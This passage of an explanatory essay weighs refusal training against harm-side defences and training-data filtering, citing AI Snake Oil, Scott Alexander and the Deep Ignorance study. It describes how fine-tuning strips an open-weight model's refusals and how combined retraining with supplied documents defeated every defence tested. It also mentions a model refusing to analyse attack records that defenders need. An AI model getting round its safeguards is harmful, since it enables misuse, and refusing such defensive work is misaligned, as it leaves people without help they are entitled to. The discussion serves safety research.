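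They say the same about disinformation and biology. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general laboratory work. On this view, refusals fail even when nobody has removed them, and they also block legitimate work. The model that refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack records had a similar problem, because the records contain the same commands whether an attacker or a defender reads them.

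Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where the harm happens, such as email scanners that catch phishing. This helps with open-weight models, because a scanner works whichever model wrote the email, and altering the model can't disable it. The approach also has drawbacks, which they acknowledge. Everyone who might be a target has to adapt, including people who never use AI.

Despite its title, the AI Snake Oil essay supports some refusals. It says that aligning models is not useless, and that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. It also says that refusing all nude images to prevent those made without consent is a worthwhile trade-off, at least where developers keep control of the model. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts several of the essay's points but rejects its general rule. It argues that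 some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that developers must decide case by case.

The reply seems right about this, and the essay's own exceptions support it. The context argument is strong for emails and general chemistry but weak for obviously harmful requests. One of the essay's empirical claims is also out of date. The essay cited work that found little added risk from open models in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but AI models have become much better at hacking since 2024.

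People whose main concern is catastrophe often give refusals little weight, because the actors they fear are the most motivated. They disagree about what should replace refusals. Some want to limit the release of open-weight models before they become truly dangerous. Others want models that follow instructions reliably, with screening by whoever hosts them, and accept that this will allow some lesser misuse.

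In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander assumes that anyone can retrain an open-weight model to do what its developer forbade, but he is still neutral about whether governments should ban such models. He expects early damage from hacking or a small biological attack to prompt governments to act before anything much worse happens. He notes that the median death toll is zero for the attacks by non-state groups in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events. He argues that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so there should be a warning.

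The median is not very reassuring by itself, because if 99 attacks kill nobody and one kills a million people, the median is still zero. Alexander thinks the best objection to his argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that no one may attempt an attack while AI would make it only slightly worse. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking will draw attention to the problem anyway.

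Most attackers are incompetent, which suggests that many of them would struggle to find and run an altered model. This favours refusal training. But their incompetence also suggests that they lack skill, and a capable model without refusals could supply some of it. Which effect is larger will depend on how easy altered models become to use.

### Filtering the training data

All these positions treat a refusal as a restriction on access to knowledge the model already has. Developers can also try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training text. This more closely resembles the change in Britain's gas supply, because it makes the product itself less dangerous.

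O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by filtering material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. An AI model first drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90 per cent of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the fuller version, a second AI model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, decided which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version removed all of them. Filtering needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model.

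They then trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), with and without filtering. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subjects and showed no loss in other abilities.

To test whether an attacker could put the knowledge back, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Several hundred steps are consistently enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the main training, so filtering lasted more than ten times as long.

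At roughly three words per four tokens, 300 million tokens is about 225 million words, or 2,500 books of 90,000 words each. An attacker would have to collect that much specialised text and know how to train a model on it. Removing refusals requires nothing comparable, because the knowledge is still in the model.

The result should be treated with caution. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and had not learned much even without filtering. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent on a test with four answers to each question. A model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about the same score. A larger model may pick up the same knowledge from fewer documents, or work it out from harmless ones. The test also used questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so it does not directly measure whether a model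 could help someone make a weapon.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information that appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. Another kind of safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences the researchers tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

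Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked in several other studies, but that one version was ineffective when researchers applied it to gpt-oss. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works best when developers remove a whole area of science or engineering. It does not produce lasting safeguards for narrower scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as toxic language and willingness to answer harmful requests. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

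This limits how much of the problem filtering can solve. Filtering is promising against biological weapons, where the feared harm is severe and depends partly on specialist knowledge. It helps much less against fraud or harassment, because a model that can write a friendly email can also write a deceptive one. The front-door argument is most plausible for fraud and harassment, so filtering and refusal training may be useful against different kinds of misuse.

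The parallel with gas is also incomplete. British households could not restore the carbon monoxide, and the safer supply eventually reached nearly all of them. A group that managed to restore a model's missing knowledge could publish the result, as people now publish models without refusals. Anyone who wanted the knowledge could also use other models trained on unfiltered data, including ones people have already downloaded.
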